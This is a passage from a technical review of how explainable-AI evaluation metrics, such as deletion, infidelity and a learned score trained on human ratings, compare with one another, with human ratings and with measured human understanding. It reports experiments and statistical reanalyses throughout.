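| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

The researchers registered five comparisons in advance. For each, they tested whether accuracy fell and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more (two extra mistakes in 20). The effect size in the next table is Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Effect size | Result |
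|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | −0.31 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | −0.76 | Lower |
| 100% to 55% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | −0.87 | Lower |
| 85% to 70% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | −0.51 | Lower |
| 70% to 55% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | −0.15 | No fall of 10 points or more |

This is good evidence that correctness affects understanding. If scores were normally distributed, an effect size of 0.87 would mean that a random participant with fully correct heatmaps outscores a random one at 55 per cent correctness about 73 per cent of the time. The three significant falls would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for five tests.

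The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent is inconclusive. The data are consistent with both no loss of accuracy and a loss of almost 15 points, so they don't show that people tolerate small errors in an explanation.

Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors make no difference. A steady decline would fit the results about as well. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points over the first step and 8.1 over the second, which left it only 4.4 points above guessing, with almost no room to fall further. To tell whether accuracy levels off because of a threshold or because it is already close to guessing, researchers would need an easier task, in which people still scored well above 50 per cent with poor heatmaps.

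Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80 per cent right, while many of the rest scored close to chance. At 70 and 55 per cent correctness, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Errors in the heatmaps thus mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule. Some people seem never to have tried to read the curve. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants across the four groups described only the highlighted areas.

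### Ratings in the same experiment

Participants also rated their heatmaps, and the ratings rose with correctness. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40 per cent at 70 per cent correctness and 37 per cent at 55 per cent correctness, even though people in the last group could barely predict the AI. If one person were picked from the 100 per cent group and another from the 55 per cent group, the one with the better heatmaps would give the more favourable answer about 61 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The 22-point difference between these two groups has a p-value of about 0.03, but the analysis was exploratory and this was one of five questions.

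Among people who saw fully correct heatmaps, those who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 depending on the question. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only when explanations were fully correct.

The data suggest this pattern but don't firmly establish it. With about 50 people per group, the difference between a correlation of 0.35 and one of zero has a p-value of about 0.08. Also, at 70 and 55 per cent correctness, participants' scores varied only slightly more than they would if everyone had guessed, so roughly three quarters of the variation was luck, which ratings can't predict. Scores in the 85 per cent group varied much more, which makes it a better test, and most of its correlations were near zero too.

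### What the experiment adds, and how small effects disappear

Baer and colleagues assigned people to heatmaps at random and changed only the position of the highlighted region, so they can conclude that the errors caused the loss of accuracy. Even a strong correlation across saliency methods can't show this. Their design also ensured that the heatmaps varied widely in correctness, whereas real methods may have similar scores.

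However, the experiment tested correctness itself rather than a metric. The researchers knew which part of each curve mattered because they had put it there. For a real network, deletion or infidelity has to estimate which parts matter, and the estimate may be poor. A metric can therefore fail to predict understanding even if correctness matters a great deal. Real explanations may also contain other kinds of error, such as scattered noise, which could harm understanding more or less than a shifted heatmap does.

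The results help to explain why comparisons of methods so often find no difference. As correctness fell from 100 to 70 per cent, people's accuracy fell by about half a point for every point of correctness lost. If two real methods were 85 and 80 per cent correct on the same scale, and the same rate applied, people's accuracy would differ by about 2.4 points. With a standard deviation of 18 points between participants, a study would need almost 900 people per method for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. With 30 people per method, about as many as Colin and colleagues had, a study could reliably detect only differences of 13 points or more. For accuracy to differ that much, one method would have to be about 27 points more correct than the other.

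## Why agreement is low, and whether it should be high

In the studies covered so far, metrics and human ratings mostly agreed on the order of 45 to 65 per cent of pairs of explanations. The metrics may be bad at measuring what they should measure, or the ratings may be a bad guide to how useful an explanation is. Or both may work well but measure different qualities, in which case they shouldn't be expected to agree. More than one of these could be true, but it matters which is the main problem, because better metrics won't help if the ratings are the wrong standard.

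### Metrics that disagree with each other

If several metrics all measured faithfulness well, they would agree with each other. In *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) compared five metrics on 35 combinations of image classifier and explanation method: deletion, infidelity, deletion gap, consensus and painted patch. The deletion gap is the area between two deletion curves, one made by removing the most important pixels first and the other by removing them last. The consensus score measures how closely a map resembles the average of the same method's maps for nine classifiers. For the painted patch score, they trained classifiers on images in which a painted patch determined the right answer, then checked whether the maps marked the patch.

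The table gives Pearson's correlations between the metrics. Lower infidelity is better, so the signs of its correlations are reversed to make a positive number always mean agreement.

| | Deletion gap | Consensus | Infidelity | Painted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Deletion gap | | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Consensus | | | 0.59 | −0.08 |
| Infidelity | | | | −0.17 |

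The average correlation is 0.24, which means two metrics agree on about 58 per cent of pairs. The exact pattern is uncertain, because with 35 combinations a measured correlation of zero is consistent with a true one anywhere from −0.33 to 0.33. The infidelity results may also depend mostly on one network, VGG16, where infidelity varied between methods hundreds of times as much as on the others. If the correlations use raw scores, the few VGG16 values would dominate infidelity's correlations with other metrics.

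In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) found little consensus among three metrics for tabular data. They also tested the metrics by taking exact explanations of a simple model and assigning a growing share of them to the wrong cases. A good metric's scores should get steadily worse as this share rises. Only the ablation metric, which changes features in order of importance and tracks the loss of accuracy, behaved this way. Scores on a second metric, which measures how far the output moves when a few top features change, didn't worsen consistently. Scores on the third, which measures how similar a method's explanations are to those of other methods, barely changed until half the explanations were misplaced. Barr and colleagues point out that because this metric measures only similarity, a bad method will score well if most of the others are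 bad too.

The metric's settings also affected which explanations scored best. On a dataset of spam emails, one version of an explanation method scored best when the metric changed up to 11 features, another when it changed 12 to 41, and a third when it changed more. With one way of changing the features, random explanations scored better than a real one.

Metrics for written explanations have similar problems. Dhaini and colleagues used two faithfulness metrics to pick explanations as examples for a language model, and the choice of metric affected which explanations they picked and how much those examples helped.

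Some of this disagreement isn't error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the usual definition of faithfulness is incomplete. It requires an explanation to reflect the model's behaviour, but doesn't specify what the explanation claims, which changed inputs should test the claim, or how to combine the results. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others.

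Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who has either too many missed payments or too much debt, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the missed payments correctly has perfect sufficiency, because they are enough for a refusal, and zero comprehensiveness, because the debt alone would also lead to a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that US lenders must send to refused applicants, which gives the principal reasons. If the notice should tell people what they need to fix, comprehensiveness is the more relevant score, because an applicant told only about the missed payments could pay every bill on time and still be refused.

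### Telling real explanations from random ones

A random explanation is unfaithful on any definition, so a faithfulness metric should at least be able to detect one. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, built 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two classifiers, pairing an explanation from a real method with one made of random numbers. Comprehensiveness rated the real explanation as more faithful about 76 per cent of the time, and sufficiency did so 74 to 75 per cent of the time.

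These results are clearly better than chance, but telling a real explanation from random numbers should be easier than telling two real explanations apart. Even a perfect metric would score below 100 per cent, though, because a random order sometimes puts the decisive word first and some of the real methods may be poor. The worst metric, which checks whether removing the top word changes the predicted class, scored the real explanation higher only 8 to 10 per cent of the time. Because its only possible results are yes and no, most pairs must have been ties, which the researchers counted as failures.

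The results for images are mixed. In Li and colleagues' example with a ResNet-50 classifier, every metric they could apply to random maps scored those maps worse on average than three real methods. But deletion barely separated random maps from Grad-CAM. Removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order lowered the classifier's probability by an average of 0.63, and removing them at random lowered it by 0.60. The deletion gap separated the two easily, at 0.42 for Grad-CAM and 0.01 for random maps. The metrics probably differ because removing scattered pixels damages any image, whether or not the pixels matter. With a random map, the damage is the same whether the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, so it cancels out of the gap.

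In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared nine real explanation methods with three fake ones: random noise, an edge detector, and a blob in the middle of the image. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three fakes below the real methods. Deletion and a similar metric that removes whole patches both ranked random noise highly on a ResNet-50. Another faithfulness metric ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on another. Changing the colour that replaced removed pixels could also reorder the methods almost completely, with a Kendall's tau below 0.2 between some of deletion's rankings.

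*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of breast scans, suggests that some of these failures come from how pixels are removed. The researchers calculated deletion scores, where lower is better, for six kinds of map on a transformer network. When they replaced parts of the scan with a value darker than any in the data, the maps scored 0.35 to 0.36, and so did a random order. When they instead blocked the network from using those parts, the maps scored 0.34 to 0.45 and the random order scored 0.51. The same maps therefore looked useless under the first procedure and informative under the second. The researchers reasonably prefer the second because the first feeds the network scans unlike any it has seen, but the second works only for transformers.

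For written explanations, random text is too obviously bad to be a useful control. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates a better one by changing what language models treat as fact. For example, one copy of a model treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and another treats her as a lawyer. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, though it is as fluent as one that mentions law. For each copy, a metric should give the matching explanation the higher score.

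Most metrics did this unreliably. One replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and measures how much the answer changes. On questions like the one about Rihanna, it was correct 82 per cent of the time for one model and 28 per cent for another. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no metric beats 50 per cent on every task and model, but in their own results a metric based on paraphrasing the reasoning did slightly better than chance throughout. It scored between 51 and 61 per cent in all eight tests, and significantly above 50 in five of them.

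Some of the lowest scores are misleading. When the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, the dots metric's score fell from 82 per cent to under 1 per cent, because almost every pair tied. On one of the four tasks, a check also suggested that the edits to the models hadn't worked properly.

### How far this limits agreement with people

If two metrics both correlate strongly with the same ratings, they must also correlate with each other. With correlations of $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the ratings, their correlation with each other is at least

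$$r_{12} \ge r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

Two metrics that each correlate at 0.8 with human ratings must correlate at 0.28 or more with each other. If each set of scores is drawn as an arrow, the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so the two metrics can be at most 74 degrees apart, and the cosine of 74 degrees is 0.28. Uncorrelated metrics are 90 degrees apart, so at least one of them must be 45 degrees or more from the ratings, which limits its correlation with them to 0.71.

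For $k$ metrics, the average correlation with the ratings has a similar limit:

$$\text{average with ratings} \le \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}{k}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average correlation between the metrics. For Li and colleagues' five metrics, $\bar r = 0.24$, so the limit is about 0.63, or agreement on roughly 72 per cent of pairs. No set of ratings of those 35 combinations could have a higher average agreement with the five metrics. This limit doesn't apply to single maps, where the metrics might correlate more or less strongly.

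These limits are far above the agreement researchers have found. For example, two unrelated metrics could each match people on 75 per cent of pairs. So disagreement between metrics shows that they can't all be good substitutes for ratings, but it doesn't explain why almost none of them are.

The failures with random explanations are more damaging. If a deletion score mostly reflects how a network reacts to black pixels, it won't correlate with much else, which probably explains part of the near-zero result for faithfulness in the PASTA dataset. But this can't fully explain low agreement. Stassin and colleagues found that two formulas for sparseness (how concentrated a map is), the Gini index and one based on entropy, ranked methods almost identically (tau of 0.94 to 1). Sparseness is easy to measure, yet it still did slightly worse than chance in PASTA. And in Baer and colleagues' experiment,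 ratings rose only modestly with correctness, even though the researchers knew exactly how correct each heatmap was.

### Ratings that don't predict usefulness

Perhaps the ratings are the weaker of the two measures, since people can like an explanation that doesn't help them.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave 39 tests to 32 undergraduates, some of whom took part twice. Participants studied a classifier's predictions and predicted its output for test cases. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In half of the study, the test cases were new inputs, and in the other half they were altered versions of inputs whose explanations participants had seen. The classifiers were right and wrong equally often on the test cases, so knowing the true answer didn't help.

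There were five kinds of explanation. LIME gave feature weights, Anchor gave a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, Prototype gave the most similar known case, and Decision Boundary gave a series of small changes that leads to a different prediction. Composite combined all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with its 95 per cent margin of error.

| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews |
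|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Anchor | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Prototype | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
| Composite | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 |

Participants in Hase and Bansal's study also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. Composite explanations received some of the best ratings but had no clear benefit, and Hase and Bansal found no sign that ratings predicted how much an explanation helped participants anticipate the model's output on altered inputs.

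This is weaker evidence against ratings than it may seem, because the study couldn't establish which explanations were helpful. Only two of the 20 changes in accuracy that Hase and Bansal report were significant (LIME on income data, and Prototype on altered inputs), and about one would be expected by chance. With margins of error of around ten points, even ratings that tracked usefulness fairly well could appear unrelated to it.

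Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found a clearer conflict. Their participants looked at photographs of 24 plates of food and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time gave its own answer, with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised. People trusted and preferred the list of ingredients, but they noticed more of the AI's mistakes when they saw the photographs of similar plates.

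In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers instead of making their own decisions. This time, participants trusted and preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI forces people to study its explanations, while people making decisions can skim them. If so, ratings depend on the rater's task, and ratings from people who only evaluate explanations may not apply to people who use them. The experiments compared only two kinds of explanation, so they show that preference and performance can conflict, but not how often.

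People can also give high ratings to explanations that mislead them. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias.

Another weakness is that people tend to form one overall impression and give it as the answer to every question. In Liedeker and colleagues' study of counterfactuals, a single factor accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in five different ratings, so at most 26 per cent is specific to the question. A metric that perfectly measured only this specific part, such as the level of detail apart from general appeal, would correlate with the rating at no more than √0.26, or 0.51. It would agree with people on about two thirds of pairs, and on fewer in practice because some of the 26 per cent is surely noise.

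Human ratings still seem useful for identifying terrible explanations. Fraud analysts gave low ratings to explanations that listed irrelevant features, and users of a question-answering system gave very low ratings when the evidence came from unrelated articles. But people don't seem able to tell which of two reasonable explanations will help them more.

If flawed human ratings were the main cause of low agreement, metrics should predict people's performance noticeably better than they predict ratings. There is little sign that they do. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, deletion, insertion and a similar metric didn't predict how much saliency maps helped people, although the experiment had too few saliency methods (six) to rule out a moderate relationship.

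### Faithful explanations that look wrong

A more radical view is that faithfulness metrics and human ratings shouldn't agree, because users can't see what happens inside a model and can only compare an explanation with their own idea of a good reason. If the model's output is based on bad reasons, a faithful explanation should look wrong to them.

Jacovi and Goldberg draw strict rules from this. They argue that researchers should keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. They also oppose comparing explanations with human-made ones, because a metric should work equally well when the model is wrong. Finally, they reject tests of how well people perform a task with an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted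 punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

The example shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. This is less of a problem for forward simulation with hidden explanations, as in Colin and colleagues' experiment, because participants had to predict outputs for new images without highlights that could hint at the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves include how accurately people can simulate a model from its explanations among existing ways to measure faithfulness.

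They also think no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must leave something out. They recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness, perhaps separately for different tasks or kinds of input. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats pursuing plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

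Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, explain why plausibility is a bad target even for researchers who care mainly about users. They consider three possible benefits of plausibility.

- **Understanding.** In their earlier study, neurosurgeons preferred heatmaps that missed part of a tumour's important features to heatmaps that also marked unexpected areas, because they struggled to make sense of the unexpected areas. Jin and colleagues argue that the remedy is to provide more information, such as what it is about an area that matters. Moving the highlights to where a surgeon expects them would only hide the problem.
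- **Transparency.** Once an explanation is faithful and people can understand it, making it resemble a human explanation reveals nothing more about the model.
- **Trust.** If a method always produces convincing explanations, it will produce them for wrong predictions too. Users may then accept the mistakes. If they notice them, they may stop trusting the model even when it is right.

Jin and colleagues instead propose that explanations should look plausible when the decision is good and implausible when it is bad. Researchers can test this by comparing plausibility ratings for right and wrong predictions. In Yu and colleagues' study, people rated maps of correctly classified photographs much higher than maps of misclassified ones, but the instructions had told them to judge the two cases differently, so the gap may partly reflect the instructions.

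The target Jin and colleagues propose isn't enough on its own, because Jacovi and Goldberg's system of words and punctuation marks would meet it perfectly. They avoid this problem by also requiring explanations to be faithful, so someone still has to measure faithfulness without relying on ratings. Their position paper reports no new experiment, but its argument about trust is convincing, because a person can use an explanation to catch a mistake only if explanations of mistakes sometimes look wrong.

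### A classifier that relies on a watermark

Suppose one photographer took most of the horse pictures in a classifier's training data and put a watermark on each, so the classifier learned to recognise horses by the watermark. For a new photograph with a horse and a watermark, it gives "horse" a probability of 0.95. Hiding the horse lowers the probability to 0.90, while hiding the watermark lowers it to 0.15.

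One saliency map marks the watermark and another marks the horse. Their comprehensiveness scores are 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 and 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so the first map scores much higher. People who rate whether the maps make sense will prefer the second. Both judgments are correct, because the classifier does rely on the watermark, and a watermark is a poor reason to call something a horse.

Now suppose the classifier uses the watermark in only some photographs and the animal in the rest. If the metric always identifies the true reason and people always prefer the map of the animal, they agree exactly when the classifier uses the animal. Agreement is 90 per cent if the watermark decides 10 per cent of photographs, but 50 per cent, no better than chance, if it decides half. Since the metric is always right in this example, agreement depends only on how often the classifier uses a sensible reason.

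The low ratings are valuable here because a user would discover the fault through them. Someone who has seen the first map can also predict that the classifier will call a cat with the watermark a horse, which they could not predict from the second map. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, saliency maps helped people most with a classifier that told huskies from wolves largely by the background.

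Li and colleagues' painted patches are a real version of the watermark. All three methods they tested on a ResNet-50 found the patch almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.998 out of 1, compared with 0.08 for random maps. A rater who didn't know about the patch would presumably have found these maps absurd. Planted cues like this let researchers check a metric against the truth without asking anyone's opinion. But planted cues are easier than real cases. The three methods nearly tied on the patch test but differed on the other metrics.

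This argument explains at most part of the low agreement. Accurate classifiers probably base many of their predictions on the object itself, so good faithfulness metrics should agree with people fairly often on ordinary photographs. In PASTA, faithfulness scores and human ratings agreed on 49 to 53 per cent of pairs. If the only cause were that the classifiers had reasons people didn't expect, they would need to have had such reasons for about half the images. Errors in the metrics are a more likely explanation for much of the disagreement.

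Researchers might also excuse any metric's low agreement with people by saying that the model must have relied on unexpected features. They could test this defence by collecting ratings for two classifiers, one known to use the object and one known to use a planted cue. A good faithfulness metric should agree with people about the first classifier and disagree about the second. If it agrees with them half the time on both, the metric is probably at fault. None of the rating studies described so far made this comparison.

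### Which metrics ratings can fairly test

The defence doesn't apply to metrics such as sparseness. The Gini index doesn't involve the model, so it can't measure faithfulness, which is why Li and colleagues left sparsity out of their benchmark. The only reason to want a sparse explanation is that people might find it easier to use. If they don't, a good sparseness score has no value. Likewise, counterfactuals with few or small changes are better advice only if people find them easier to follow.

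| Metrics | What they should measure | Are ratings a fair test? | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, insertion, infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | What drives the output | No | Models with planted cues |
| Tests of a language model's stated reasons | What drives the answer | No | Models with edited knowledge |
| Max-sensitivity | Steadiness under small changes | Only for its benefit to users | Known cues, and comparisons that people can see |
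| Sparseness, complexity | Ease of use | Yes | Ratings of ease, reading time, tests of understanding |
| Pointing game, overlap with a human explanation | Match with human reasons | Yes | Ratings of plausibility |
| Sparsity and proximity of counterfactuals | Effort | Yes | Choices by people who would have to act |
| Closeness to real data | Realism | Yes, if raters know the subject | Ratings by experts |
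| Oracle score | Whether the new outcome would hold | No | Other models trained for the same task |

Stability is the property for which it is hardest to say whether metrics should agree with human ratings. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the common tests of faithfulness, on the assumption that a model's reasoning is similar when it makes similar decisions about similar inputs. If stability is a test of faithfulness, ratings are irrelevant to max-sensitivity. But people may also value stability for its own sake, in which case ratings are a fair test of the metric. Either way, stability is not enough to make an explanation good, since a map that is the same for every input is perfectly stable.

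A fair test also needs the right question, because we can't learn much about how quickly people can read a sparse map from asking whether they trust it. PASTA's question about how easy the maps were to understand was a fair test, and sparseness failed it, at least for saliency maps of photographs and the 24 people who rated them. Tests of speed or understanding could still show a benefit that the raters didn't notice.

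Whether a metric should agree with human ratings also depends on what people claim it shows. A good deletion score can be evidence that an explanation is faithful even if everyone dislikes the explanation. But if a bank cites that score to show that its customers will understand why it refused them, that is a claim about people, and asking the customers is a fair way to check it.

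## Metrics trained on human ratings

Standard formulas rarely match human ratings well, so some researchers train a model to predict the ratings instead. The model is still a functionally grounded metric, because it scores new explanations without human judges. Since it is trained on human ratings, it should agree with them better than chance, at least on explanations like those in its training data. The harder tests are whether it predicts other people's ratings, whether it works on other explanation methods, and whether a much simpler rule would do as well.

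### The PASTA-score

Kazmierczak and colleagues trained the *PASTA-score* on the 1-to-5 ratings in the PASTA dataset. It works in four steps.

1. A program lays the heatmap over the photograph, much as the annotators saw it. If the explanation is a list of concepts, the program joins the 15 most important ones into a line of text.
2. A *vision-language model*, a network that represents pictures and text in the same way, turns the result into a list of numbers. The researchers use existing models such as CLIP and SigLIP without training them further.
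3. The program adds the class that the classifier predicted.
4. A small neural network converts all this into a predicted rating. Its training penalises both inaccurate ratings and pairs of explanations in the wrong order.

The small network receives only the predicted class from the classifier. It can learn which explanations look convincing, but it can't check whether they are faithful.

For each of five runs, the researchers randomly chose 70 per cent of the images and 70 per cent of the 46 combinations of method and classifier for training. They tested the score only on explanations whose image and combination were both new. The table gives Spearman's correlations with the final ratings, using SigLIP. For comparison, it includes the size of the correlations for max-sensitivity, the most successful standard metric on this dataset.

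| Question | PASTA-score | Max-sensitivity | One annotator | One annotator, own vote excluded (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (matches own reasons) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Q2 (trust) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Q3 (easy to understand) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Q4 (anyone could understand) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Q5 (change, same prediction) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
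| Q6 (change, new prediction) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The PASTA-score would order about 67 per cent of pairs the same way as the annotators on Q1, but only 57 or 58 per cent on Q3 to Q6.

The published human figures are too high for a fair comparison, because an annotator's own vote may count towards the final rating. The last column estimates how well an annotator would match the other four annotators of the same explanation, treating the most common vote as if it were an average. By this estimate, annotators still match human ratings much better than the PASTA-score does.

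The PASTA-score compares less favorably with max-sensitivity, a formula that uses no ratings, than with chance. It is clearly ahead on Q1 and Q2, but its lead on the other questions is small. The two columns don't cover quite the same explanations, since max-sensitivity applies only to saliency maps. Q5 and Q6 are also unusually hard for the PASTA-score because they ask how much an explanation changed, while the network, as the paper describes it, takes only the original version as input.

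In an experiment in the appendix, Kazmierczak and colleagues removed the predicted class from the input. The correlation for Q1, which asks whether the explanation suits that class, hardly changed (from 0.501 to 0.497). The vision-language model can often infer the predicted class from the photograph, but not when the classifier is wrong, so the score may depend mostly on the general look of the map.

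### How new the test explanations were

The researchers split the training and test data by combination of method and classifier, although they say that no explanation method appears in both. The network could therefore train on Grad-CAM maps from one classifier and be tested on Grad-CAM maps from another. Some methods also produce very similar maps. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGradCAM have the same average sparseness (0.65) and almost the same max-sensitivity and ratings. Testing on one of them after training on the other two gives little evidence of how the network would perform on a truly new method.

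One check did use new methods. An earlier version of the paper, but not the final one, compared the PASTA-score with a benchmark that measures how closely saliency maps resemble those of a model trained to imitate people. The benchmark ranked RISE first, Grad-CAM second and guided backpropagation last. The PASTA-score put Grad-CAM first (3.15), just ahead of RISE (3.11), and guided backpropagation last (1.85). The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs of methods, and a random order would do at least that well half the time, though Kazmierczak and colleagues call the rankings consistent.

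### Making maps to please the score

To make a saliency map, RISE hides random parts of an image many times and records the classifier's probability for the predicted class each time. The map is a weighted average of the random masks, with more weight on masks that kept the probability high. Kazmierczak and colleagues changed the weights to

$$w = \lambda\, S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{class}}$$

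where $S_{\text{PASTA}}$ is the PASTA-score and $S_{\text{class}}$ the classifier's probability. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary RISE. With $\lambda = 1$ the classifier's probabilities have no effect on the map. They published results for two images, using a faithfulness metric for which higher is better.

| Image | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home or hotel | PASTA-score | 4.13 | 4.19 | 4.32 |
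| | Faithfulness | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.033 |
| Renaissance building | PASTA-score | 2.82 | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.069 | 0.073 | 0.067 |

When the researchers optimised for the PASTA-score alone ($\lambda = 1$), the maps marked some areas for no good reason and missed others. Faithfulness fell by two thirds for the first image but barely changed for the second. They warn that such maps may not be useful.

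It is unclear whether people would prefer the optimised maps. The paper reports no human ratings of them, and the PASTA-score rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points, while its typical error in predicting a rating is about one point.

Using the PASTA-score to choose among existing maps seems safer than optimising a map to raise the score, because every candidate is already an attempt to explain the classifier. Optimisation can produce maps that no explanation method would. Choosing the highest-scoring map for each image gave an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the methods.

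### Language models as judges

A language model can also rate explanations, either from a prompt alone or after training on human ratings. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* tested both methods on CounterEval, the dataset of 30 written counterfactual scenarios. The study averaged people's ratings of each scenario on eight qualities and sorted the averages into low, medium and high. Models that were only prompted chose the right group 45 to 63 per cent of the time, and models trained on human ratings did so 74 to 85 per cent of the time.

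The team compares these figures with 33 per cent for random guessing. That baseline is too low, because the three groups weren't equally common for every quality. No scenario averaged below 3.9 out of 6 for understandability, for instance, so "low" should never have been the right answer. Always choosing the most common group for each quality would be a better baseline. The team also made some scenarios extreme on purpose, which probably makes them easier to sort than ordinary counterfactuals.

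The 85 per cent comes from a test in which the models had already trained on ratings of other qualities of the same scenarios. People who like a scenario tend to rate it highly on everything, so those ratings reveal much of the answer. On six scenarios left out of training, the best model scored 81 per cent. It was right about trust only half the time and about feasibility two thirds of the time, although these two qualities best predict people's satisfaction.

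Newer studies give mixed results, and many are too small to be conclusive. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), three language models judged explanations that other models had given of their own answers. None of the judges' ratings correlated significantly with those from a user study. The highest correlation was 0.50, with a p-value of 0.10, which implies only about 12 data points and a 95 per cent interval from −0.1 to 0.8. Two of the judges agreed closely about trustworthiness (r = 0.86) even though neither correlated significantly with the user ratings, so agreement between judges does not show that they agree with people. The third judge agreed with neither of the other two.

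*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models' and a legal expert's judgments of whether highlighted passages justified a classifier's predictions about European Court of Human Rights cases. Agreement (kappa) was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, but with 30 documents the confidence intervals were too wide to rely on these figures.

Agreement between models and people also depends on which quality they are judging. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and several language models judged 24 explanations of software failures. The models agreed well with the people on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful next step, but less well on whether it was brief enough. The people were never unanimous about brevity either, which limited how closely any model could match them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers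 in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) covers explanations of a network's internal parts. It reports a kappa of 0.48 between models and people on whether the plan for testing an explanation was sound, and leaves that criterion out of its official metrics.

Some high agreement figures come from lenient measures. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) reports agreement of 0.77 to 0.81 between a model and people on 192 cases, using a measure that gives credit for near misses on a scale from 0 to 4. If a difference of one point counted as full agreement, two random scores would agree 52 per cent of the time. Chance agreement would be even higher if most explanations got similar scores.

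*XAI-Arena* (2026), a framework for judging explanations with language models, notes that a judge's ratings can also change with the wording of the prompt or the choice of model. Oliva and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their review of metrics for generated text. Language models' ratings correlated with human ratings better than older metrics did, but only at low to moderate levels.

### Building a score from about 80 labels

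The PASTA team collected 633,000 ratings, which few teams can do. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general way to build a score from far fewer. A language model first writes about 17 candidate metrics for the task, such as "Does the travel plan stay within budget?". The program adds candidates from a library of 48 existing metrics and narrows the pool to the 30 that seem most relevant. It then fits a regression to predict the human labels and refits it using only the five metrics with the largest weights. Finally, it reports each metric and its weight.

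The regression uses *partial least squares*, which combines overlapping metrics into a single score chosen to vary as closely as possible with the labels. This works better than ordinary regression when there are nearly as many metrics as labels. It might have helped Liedeker and colleagues, who had seven metrics and only 20 or 24 training explanations, although no regression can extract much from so few examples.

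Ryan and colleagues tested how much data the method needs on three datasets, and results stopped improving after about 80 labels. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.15 to 0.38 over five tasks, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for a language model given only the annotators' instructions. For simplified sentences, tau was 0.32, which means agreement on about 66 per cent of pairs.

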